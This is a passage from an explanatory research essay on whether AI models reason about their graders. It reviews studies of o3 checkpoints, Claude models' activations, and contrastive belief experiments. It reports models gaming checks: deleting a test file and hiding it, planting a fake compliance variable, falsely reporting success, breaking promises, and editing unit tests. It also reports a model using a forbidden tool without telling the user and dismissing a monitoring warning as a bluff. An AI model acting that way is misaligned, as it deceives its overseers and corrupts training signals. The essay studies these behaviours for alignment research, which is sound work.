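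METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a similar motive in a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. This is only one incident, but it is direct evidence that uncertainty about a grader can motivate agents to act.

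Hiding the criteria can therefore reduce a model's information about the grader while increasing what it would gain from finding out more. In the two-grader example, that gain was 0.17 at a probability of 2/3, and it would be zero if the model could already identify the grader. Whether a model looks for that information probably depends on what it can access. A model with no tools and one submission can only guess the criteria from the prompt and its training, while one with repeated submissions and access to other files may be able to find evidence of them.

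## Do models reason about their graders during training?

A model that could work out what its grader rewards might still never think about it. To find out whether it does, developers can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine its activations for concepts that never appear in the text. In 2026, OpenAI published evidence from written reasoning, and Anthropic published evidence mostly from activations. Both companies' evidence came from training their own frontier models.

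### Checkpoints from one training run

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from part of the training that produced o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). This part of the training aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training.

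The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move by using knowledge from outside the game. In a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model asked to fix a bug is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run, but not if the task says that certain tests will run and it reasons only about those. Reasoning can count as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, in an evaluation or talking to a real user, and even if its guesses are wrong.

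A narrower measure counts only cases where the model writes that a scenario seems to be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). On a set of alignment evaluations, this rose from 2% of attempts early in the run to 20.6% late in it, although the training included no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which were hard engineering problems. Metagaming in the broader sense, which an AI monitor judged by reading the model's reasoning, rose on both kinds of evaluation.

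The researchers looked more closely at five tests. In one, a model privately fills in a survey that will help decide what powers a later deployment gets. It must then give a copy of its answers to a review board that will deny upgrades to a model that seems to seek power. A late checkpoint reasoned that the board couldn't check the copy, but that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions and penalise any changes. In another test, Impossible Coding Task, a model gets a software problem it can't solve and may falsely claim to have solved it. The late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In Log Falsification, a model has logged values above a required limit and is under pressure to falsify the logs. The checkpoint considered that an AI judge might rate how believable its answer was, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords.

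The checkpoint's reasoning showed a reasonable general idea of how graders work, including hidden tests, AI judges and keyword checks, but was much less clear about which one applied. In the survey test, later checkpoints considered a wider range of possibilities for what was being rewarded, while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it started.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that in Log Falsification, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per attempt and per message stayed roughly constant. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain the rise in that test. It may still have contributed in others, because reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, which gives them more chances to mention anything, including graders.

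The reasoning also depended on the consequences of the score. In Sandbagging QA, a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one version, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose over the run in the first version but not in the second. High scores had no downside in the second version, so the model had less to gain from thinking about how the evaluators would use its results. If training had simply made the model more likely to mention evaluations, mentions should have risen in both versions.

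Counting such reasoning is hard because the model's vocabulary changed during training. It began using words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight that the task never mentioned, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for almost anything related to safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A monitor would miss some of this reasoning if it looked only for obvious words such as "grader", and would misread some if it took "Redwood" literally.

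### After alignment training

The table compares the share of attempts that contained metagaming for the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, which had also been through alignment training.

| Test | Late capabilities checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Alignment training does not necessarily remove metagaming, because it rewards the right action whatever the reason for it. A model that expected to be rewarded for following every instruction could do well by slightly adjusting that expectation, without adopting the values the training was meant to teach. In Sandbagging QA, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that some of the alignment training Apollo and OpenAI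 tried at least doubled a model's awareness of being evaluated.

The drop in Log Falsification is ambiguous. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, and so had no need to consider who might notice a false one. Or it may have learned to stop writing about graders while still taking them into account. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% at the same time, but that is consistent with both explanations, since a model that silently predicted a reward for honesty would also stop falsifying its logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on a way to distinguish the two.

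Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of recent internal Codex traffic, OpenAI manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. These rates can't be compared because they come from different models and use different units. Both are probably underestimates, because reviewers checked only cases that had already been flagged.

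Low rates of metagaming in deployment don't necessarily mean low rates in training, because ordinary conversations differ from training tasks. The o3 checkpoints almost never metagamed on very simple Python exercises or in single-turn chats about AI research, but they often did when the task was to fix the bugs in a codebase.

### Turning activations into words

If a model can think about its grader without mentioning it, the model's written reasoning will understate how often this happens. Anthropic has tried to detect such cases with an activation verbalizer, a network that translates a model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. The verbalizer is part of a natural language autoencoder, which learns to compress activations into text and reconstruct the activations from that text.

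A probe tests for a concept that researchers choose in advance, whereas a verbalizer can generate any description. The verbalizer can therefore reveal things nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce plausible descriptions of things that aren't there. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

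A test of Claude Mythos 5 illustrates the second problem. An investigator led the model through a ritual of "releasing" its safety training, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would prevent such exercises. The model calmly declined and said it wouldn't sabotage anything. The verbalizer's descriptions of the same passage mentioned weighing sabotage and called the company an adversary. Anthropic cautions that the whole conversation was about autonomy and resistance to retraining, so the descriptions may reflect the topic rather than the model's own attitude. Similarly, in a coding task, the verbalizer could mention grading because the task involves tests, scores and instructions to make the tests pass, even if the model isn't thinking about its own reward.

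### A false marker and a deleted test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it released only to selected partners. It describes two episodes from training. In the first, the model had to complete a task without using macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True` at the top of its script. Nothing in the script used the variable, which the verbalizer described as a compliance marker aimed at possible checkers. Other descriptions mentioned what the grader was likely to check, including the state of the files, though the model wrote nothing about grading.

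In the second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests and referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens.

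The first episode is better evidence of unprompted thinking about a grader. The unused variable is odd, and even without the verbalizer, the obvious explanation is that the model was trying to fool an automatic check. In the second episode, the prompt included the information that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. This gave the model good reason to think about its grader, but it could also have led the verbalizer to mention grading even if the model wasn't thinking about it.

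Anthropic also examined the second episode with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that researchers can try to interpret. A feature associated with knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the tests, but the researchers found no feature for grader awareness. They suspect that their sparse autoencoder was too limited to represent the concept, and they are inclined to trust the verbalizer because it mentioned grading on so many tokens. But if the topic of testing led the verbalizer to mention grading mistakenly on one token, it could have done the same on many others, so the descriptions aren't independent evidence.

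Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour in either episode. The episodes also don't show whether the model correctly predicted what the grader would check, whether the false marker passed any check, or whether deleting the tests improved the model's score.

### How common is it in training?

Anthropic estimated that the activations of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, indicated awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompts nor the responses mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the tendency to reason about grading as a trend worth watching, though with only modest effects on behaviour.

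Anthropic studied this in more depth for Claude Mythos 5, using coding tasks from reinforcement learning. The version it analysed differed from the released model in important ways, so the results may not carry over to it exactly. The researchers ran the verbalizer on the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's own text in each episode, and had a judge look for mentions of grading in the descriptions. A Claude model then reviewed each candidate along with a summary of the episode and the surrounding text. It decided whether the episode showed unwritten grader awareness and, if so, whether that awareness was "nominal", meaning the model merely registered that a grader existed, or "exploitative", meaning it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

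With 50 tokens per episode, this method can miss awareness or find it where there is none. If a model is thinking about a grader on 10% of its tokens, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). At 1% of tokens, the chance is about 61%. If the verbalizer wrongly mentions a grader on 1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, 39% of episodes with no awareness will contain at least one false mention. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the second review catches false alarms.

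Most of the grader awareness was nominal rather than exploitative. Both kinds were considerably more common in coding environments that Anthropic had classified as having a high risk of "grader hacking" (exploiting an AI judge to earn more reward), and the exploitative kind occurred almost exclusively there. Training may have taught the model to think about graders where doing so earns more reward. The way a model presents its work can affect an AI judge's score but not the result of a unit test.

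Anthropic compared the verbalizer's results with those of simpler probes. To make one probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations on the sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" and on a version saying that an AI judge would grade the code on its style, then took the difference between the two. Activations aligned more closely with this difference in episodes from the high-risk environments and, within those environments, in the episodes that the verbalizer had marked as grader-aware.

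This agreement makes a pure hallucination less likely, but the two methods may be less consistent with each other than this suggests. When Anthropic used similar methods to measure whether Mythos 5 thought it was in an evaluation, the verbalizer, the probes and the model's answers to follow-up questions correlated only weakly with one another. Anthropic says the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy. Anthropic also tried and failed to detect grader awareness in Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders.

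In the high-risk environments, both kinds of grader awareness increased over the course of training, with nominal awareness rising more. A separate monitor checked the written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task, and the number of episodes it flagged also rose. It flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer did, which may be partly due to false alarms from the verbalizer and partly due to awareness that the model didn't put into words. The rise in all three measures is better evidence than the level of any one of them, because a method with a constant error rate would still show a real trend. The rise would be less convincing if the text of the episodes had also changed in ways that caused more false alarms from the verbalizer.

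Later evidence suggests that grader awareness persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that analyses of the model's activations again detected cases of it. Anthropic also used Claude models to summarise and review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and found some instances of Opus 5 trying to satisfy criteria it had inferred instead of doing the requested task. Yet in Anthropic's behavioural tests, Opus 5 voiced suspicions of being evaluated less often than Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Because voiced suspicion fell while activation analyses still detected grader awareness, it would be risky to use the first as a measure of the second.

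### What happens when researchers suppress it

For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested for causation as well as correlation by steering the model while it worked on tasks from the high-risk environments. The researchers used three contrasts like those behind the probes, such as writing code versus writing code in a style that exploits an AI judge, and pushed the model's activations away from the grading-related side of each. As a control, they did the same with an irrelevant contrast between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The push was weak enough that output quality barely suffered.

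The researchers tracked three of the model's habits that they believed the graders encouraged: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less frequent and reduced the part of the reward that depended on behaviour. That part of the reward fell most for the most specific of the three contrasts. The substance of the code and the model's approach to the problems stayed largely the same.

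This is the best evidence so far that something in a model's internal representation of grading helps it earn reward. It implies modest knowledge, since the model seems to have learned how to present its work to these particular judges, but the model may not be predicting their judgments. Training could have linked signs of being graded directly to habits that had scored well, so that the model follows those habits without representing what the judge will think. Steering would disrupt such a link just as it would disrupt a prediction. The contrasts may also have included information about style. Anthropic says that a contrast it used to study evaluation awareness may have changed how friendly and conversational the model was.

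A second experiment showed that grader awareness only partly explains how the model presents its work, and other features of the training prompts must also influence it. Awareness was generally low in coding sessions from the company's internal deployment, so the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use. They made the user's request more realistic and added parts of the software that runs the deployed model. The edits made the habits less common and reduced the reward, but lowered measured grader awareness only modestly.

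Anthropic doesn't think these results are cause for concern about the model's alignment. It does worry that a model that behaves well mainly when it detects a grader may behave differently in deployment.

### The dispute over reading transcripts

Critics disagree about whether such evidence exaggerates or understates how much models think about graders. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects to the concept of metagaming and to how people read the transcripts. The essay points out that a model sees only text, and that any capable model will consider where that text came from. A test scenario has an author with something in mind, so wondering what that author wants is part of understanding the request. On this view, it is unclear what "outside the story" means, and a model can't know which thoughts its developers consider out of bounds.

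The critic also distinguishes a habit instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a habit keeps doing what worked in training after circumstances change, while a model pursuing reward adapts. The essay's example is Claude Opus models overstating their success. They readily agree that a particular user dislikes this, but keep doing it. If they were trying to please the user, or even an AI judge standing in for the user, knowing this should change their behaviour.

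One of the metagaming study's authors replied that the essay had treated an unusually confusing transcript as typical. In that transcript, the o3 checkpoint had to say whether a question was part of its developers' oversight process, and it answered wrongly after long deliberation. The study included the transcript to show how hard such reasoning is to classify, though the author conceded that the original post should have explained this. The author added that the study never called metagaming harmful in itself. It found no sign of the villainous persona that some other training experiments have produced. Other transcripts are less puzzling. In one, the model decides not to break a rule because a monitor might see it, although nobody has mentioned a monitor.

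By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than it had first seemed. The critic already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and had found the transcripts eye-opening. The study's author agreed that the concept was loosely defined and that the field's tools were crude. The researchers had warned when the study came out that the reasoning often fit several contradictory explanations of the model's actions. The two sides still disagree about how much of a model's behaviour is habit. Transcripts are poorly suited to settling this, and experiments that change what a model believes about its grader test it more directly.

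*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes nearly the opposite criticism, arguing that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It also notes that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That concern applies equally to the Mythos 5 measurements, in which a Claude model decided which of another Claude model's episodes counted as grader-aware.

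Both criticisms can be correct. Whether a model mentions a grader doesn't prove whether the grader influenced its answer.

### Are the guesses right?

How often models think about graders depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. The rate was about one in 10,000 internal Codex conversations, counting only written reasoning that a human confirmed. It was about one in 20 of the sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, measured from activations, and more than half of o3's attempts at the impossible coding problem, a test designed to put the model under pressure. None of these figures shows whether the model's beliefs about its grader were correct.

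Models that think more about graders may not know more about them. The o3 checkpoints' written awareness of alignment evaluations rose tenfold, but their ability to tell evaluations from real interactions when asked didn't improve significantly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have made the model more inclined to mention evaluations without making it any better at recognizing them.

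A model could also recognise a test and still misjudge what it rewards. OpenAI gives the example of an alignment evaluation in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model may correctly conclude that someone is testing its alignment, but wrongly conclude that it should always follow instructions. It would then predict a reward for complying when the test rewards refusing.

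Successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments during this part of o3's training. If the model had often recognized a grader's mistakes and been willing to exploit them, reward hacking should have become more common. The low rate is hard to interpret because the environments may have had few flaws, or the model may have noticed flaws and not exploited them. Still, it shows that a model can think about graders more and more without successfully hacking them more often.

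Claude Opus 5 may have imagined a grader when there was none. During internal use at Anthropic, it fetched a web page with a command-line tool after its instructions had ruled this out, and it didn't tell the user. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its actions, although it was not in training and could earn no reward. Its expectation of being observed had some basis, because Anthropic's monitoring system was running and caught the violation. But a model that can't distinguish a monitor from a grader would poorly predict what training will reinforce.

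For each training episode, developers have a record of the model's reasoning, the grader's rules or rubric, and the reward. They could find the episodes in which a model makes a specific claim about its grader, such as that hidden tests will run or that a judge will penalise a deleted file, and check how often such claims are true. They could also compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as always expecting hidden tests in coding tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

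## Where do a model's beliefs about graders come from, and do they change its behaviour?

A model can get its beliefs about graders from three sources. Its training text includes papers and blog posts about how developers score models. Earlier reinforcement learning leaves it with habits and expectations that suited past graders. The prompt may also state, truthfully or not, what the current grader rewards.

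In experiments on this question, researchers say a model believes a claim if it answers questions and acts as though the claim were true. To test whether a belief affects the model's behaviour, they change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested the influence of training text. The researchers trained models on two large sets of invented documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one set, Claude always hacks its rewards, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

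The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks where they could cheat in small ways. In one task, the models had to write a persuasive review of a phone, and playing down its reported faults counted as reward hacking.

| Model | Hacking rate before | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (an internal model) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
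| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Not every model followed this pattern. In one smaller model the pro-hacking documents did not raise the hacking rate, and in another the anti-hacking documents did not lower it. Some of the criteria were also vague enough that an innocent answer could count as a hack.

The anti-hacking documents raised the share of XL's responses that reasoned about maximising reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, even as its hacking rate fell. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. A model that reasons about reward more often can therefore still hack less, depending on what it believes earns the reward.

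Further training removed most of the worst effects. After a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. More realistic training brought this to zero, or close enough that the difference could be chance. It also removed the increase in deception, except under one method, which left deceptive reasoning slightly elevated (1.5% against 0.1%). Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may not be statistically significant. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents lasted through reinforcement learning but not supervised training on example conversations.

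A belief can also go unexpressed until later training brings it out. In a follow-up experiment, supervised training left all the models with little reasoning about reward. The researchers then trained them with a grader that accepted hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

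Hu and colleagues present this as preliminary work. They used 92 million tokens of anti-hacking text and 150 million of pro-hacking text at the end of pretraining, which makes the claims much more prominent than in an ordinary training corpus. The documents also mixed claims about what earns reward with claims about Claude's character, so a model might have hacked more because it expected graders to reward hacking, or because it had learned that Claude is the sort of model that hacks.

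### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these explanations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as representing a grader and conditioning behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they wrote documents that describe only what various parties want and never how a model responds.

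The researchers first tried teaching a model that graders reward some harmless coding style and then counting how often it used that style, but this failed because of a problem they call belief transfer. In one trial, they took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that a fictional EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model might use a style that graders reward because it infers that users like it too.

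Their solution was to set the grader against someone else. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary for-loops. They train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the difference in their behaviour is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions

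The table works this out for three imaginary models.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Belief transfer can't easily explain a positive gap, because both copies were told explicitly that users want the opposite. A general tendency to use comprehensions can't easily explain it either, because it would raise both rates and cancel out.

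Each set of preferences took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, in formats such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, so that the model wouldn't favour the grader's preferences merely because it had seen more text about them. Besides comprehensions, they used two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop at once. They also tested the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership and against the fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should have little influence on how a model programs.

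### Checking the measure on known cases

Nobody knows in advance how much an ordinary model follows its grader, so a large gap could be an artefact of the documents. The researchers therefore tried the method on models whose results they could predict from the training.

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the unit tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward-hacking version. These figures agree with Redwood's earlier impression that the gpt-oss model had adopted reward hacking more strongly than the Kimi model.

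This result also bears on how earlier reinforcement shapes a model's beliefs. Being rewarded for one kind of cheating seems to have made the gpt-oss model more responsive to graders in general, since the invented documents never mentioned editing tests and Redwood's training never involved a grader that favoured or penalised list comprehensions. It also left the model with some false expectations. When the researchers asked it a simple question about which coding style users prefer, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. In those cases it typically started looking for the answer in a code repository, on the web or in a hidden message, though the chat offered none of these.

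The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. On three harder sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well of the three. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing model had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at establishing whom it favours in absolute terms.

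### What changed while o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3, the same run in which reasoning about graders became more common. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

They reported the gaps in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to 93.1%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5.

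Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap between the grader and each of the three alternatives grew from the early checkpoint to the late one (estimated probability essentially 100%). The gaps among the three alternatives changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more likely to follow whatever they had read, those gaps would probably have grown too.

The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of ordinary multi-step programming exercises. On a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, there was only a 17% chance that the gap between the grader and users had grown. The researchers don't know why the results differed across these sets.

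The most serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents more often in the middle of a task, although all the checkpoints could recall them when asked directly. When the researchers counted only responses that correctly recalled someone's preference, the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten alignment-themed sets of tasks, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual sample. Part of the rise may come from the model thinking of the grader's preferences more readily, rather than being more willing to follow them. This distinction matters a lot for understanding why a model behaves as it does in training, though it may not matter much for predicting what it will do.

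These results come from one training run, so they show only that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about a grader.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty instead. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

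They then gave both copies a programming task that the model can finish only with a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, it has to promise a supervisor never to use it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

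The belief changed the odds about twofold for the early checkpoint and 68-fold for the late one. The pattern was similar on Log Falsification, a test that puts a model under pressure to report false figures.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, but it had done so about as often before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. One reading is that the checkpoint already expected graders to reward finished work, so only the belief about honesty was new to it. It might instead have had a habit of finishing tasks whatever the grader rewarded, but then learning that the grader rewards honesty should not have changed its behaviour so much. The documents described dilemmas much like this one, which probably made the belief easier to apply than it would be on an unfamiliar task.

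In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards breaking a commitment as a serious failure. It then considered what the grader would do, concluded that the unit tests would fail if it left the task unfinished, made the promise, and then broke it.

### Beliefs stated in the prompt

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take far less work than writing thousands of documents, and it sometimes changes the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

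*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar test on the o3 run, with the parities reversed. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn the reward, and the "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint. The rate varied greatly with the prompt's wording, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed more than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had had safety training.

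To check whether the model followed the hint only because it was so conspicuous, the researchers renamed the field that held it. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it had a name such as "cost" or "loss", where a high value is bad, so it was responding to what the words meant. By the end of training, it would even decode and follow a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

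The gaming rate stayed above zero even when the model was told that following the hint would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to. It also stayed above zero when the model was warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the user's instructions. In several cases the model decided that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to check.

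That last response shows that prompts are an unreliable way to give a model a belief, because the model also considers why someone put the statement there. The researchers who built the toy environment warn that its results partly measure which interpretation a model tends to favour, because it considers nearly every plausible one.

The same difficulty spoiled an attempt to measure the grader gap from prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that both the early and late o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader's stated preference, but the results didn't show the growth seen with the documents. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they were in the user's message, the gap against users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gaps against the leadership were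 almost equal, at 50 and 48.

GPT-5.5 was even less stable. With the preferences in the user's message, its two grader gaps were +19 and +40 points, but they fell to −9 and −5 after the researchers added a short tag that encouraged it to wonder what the task was for. Some models recognised the conflict as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would actually reward that. Such a model would look loyal to users on this measure even though it was acting as a reward-seeker.

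### Acting on a belief and having a true one

The contrastive experiments are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can cause behaviour. They don't show that models form accurate beliefs, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and deliberately made them false. The odd-number tests also told the model the grader's preference. None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out that preference from its own rewards or from the appearance of a task.

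The researchers used AI graders to scan about 80,000 responses for any suspicion that the beliefs had been planted, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They found only one response that showed it, in which a model wondered whether what it knew about the grader might be a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model had written down, but the models' behaviour also suggests that they accepted the false beliefs.

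A model that acts readily on its beliefs about graders therefore does worse when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose it believes that its grader rewards single quotation marks, but the real grader only runs unit tests. Its single-quoted programs would pass no more often than its others, so their average advantage would be no higher. The grader gap would be large even though the model's forecast of what the grader rewards was wrong.

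The models had read that graders value completion, and had to infer only what this implied for a particular promise and a particular tool. That inference is part of forecasting a reward, but it is easy when the general rule is already known.

A model may not use a belief even when it has learned it well. The leadership-pleasing model correctly stated EU law's preference every time when it was taught about EU law alone, but only 27% of the time when it was taught about the leadership as well, even though the EU law documents were the same. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one that would please the leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also notes that models seem to use what they have learned less reliably in complex tasks, which is where developers would most like to know what a model expects of its grader.

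### Pursuit and avoidance

A model can use knowledge of what a grader rewards either to collect the reward or to avoid the rewarded behaviour, so that training has nothing to strengthen. Exploration hacking requires this avoidance, but almost all the evidence from these experiments concerns models collecting the reward.

Evidence of reward-seeking therefore bears on a model's ability to withhold, not its inclination to. The late o3 checkpoint could hold a belief about its grader, recall it during a task and act on it, and a model that wanted to withhold would need all three abilities. But o3 used them to earn more reward. Such a model helps an evaluator who wants to see the most it can do, provided that the grader rewards the right thing.

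The grader gap could in principle detect a model that avoids whatever its grader rewards, because the gap would be negative. A model loyal to users would also have a negative gap, as the table of imaginary models shows, but testing several rivals would distinguish the two. The loyal model should have a strongly negative gap against users and little or none against a fictional EU law, while the avoidant model should have a negative gap against every rival. The o3 checkpoints showed no such pattern on average. This is only weak evidence that they wouldn't withhold anything, since a model has no obvious reason to protect its use of quotation marks from training.

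Whether a reward-seeking model might also withhold depends on why it seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such a model has no reason to withhold, because doing so gives up reward now to influence a future it doesn't care about. A schemer, which seeks reward only as a means to some longer-term goal, might earn full marks on most tasks and hold back on the few where training threatened that goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model, and their measure can't distinguish them.

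People have tried to tell them apart by how brazen the behaviour is. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that a schemer wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, because doing so reveals its misalignment for almost no gain. One of the environment's creators disagreed, saying that no training had penalised the checkpoint for such behaviour, and that a model might reasonably judge that nobody would respond to a trick with odd numbers by retraining it heavily enough to remove a hidden goal. The reply seems right to me, though it shows only that a schemer could behave this way.

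 That makes the brazenness weak evidence either way.

Training is also more likely to expose a false belief about the grader when the belief leads a model to pursue an action than when it leads the model to avoid one. The grader scores the action each time the model tries it, and if it earns no extra reward, training should not strengthen it. If the model never takes the action, the grader never scores it, so the false belief can last for the whole run.

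## Can a model anticipate the reward for a strategy it has never tried?

Training computes advantages only for sampled rollouts, so it never computes one for a strategy the model hasn't used, however highly the grader would have scored it. Updates from other rollouts can still make that strategy more or less likely, because they change the same parameters, but they don't reflect the reward the strategy would have received.

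To hold such a strategy back, a model would have to predict the strategy's reward in some other way. It could use a description of what graders reward, reason by analogy with strategies that have scored well, or plan an output in detail and work out how the grader would score it.

### Three degrees of novelty

The easiest case is a strategy the model has read about. Many papers describe models that edit unit tests so that every test passes, and a model trained on those papers could predict that the same trick would work elsewhere. It would still have to judge whether the description fits its own grader, which might run an unedited copy of the tests.

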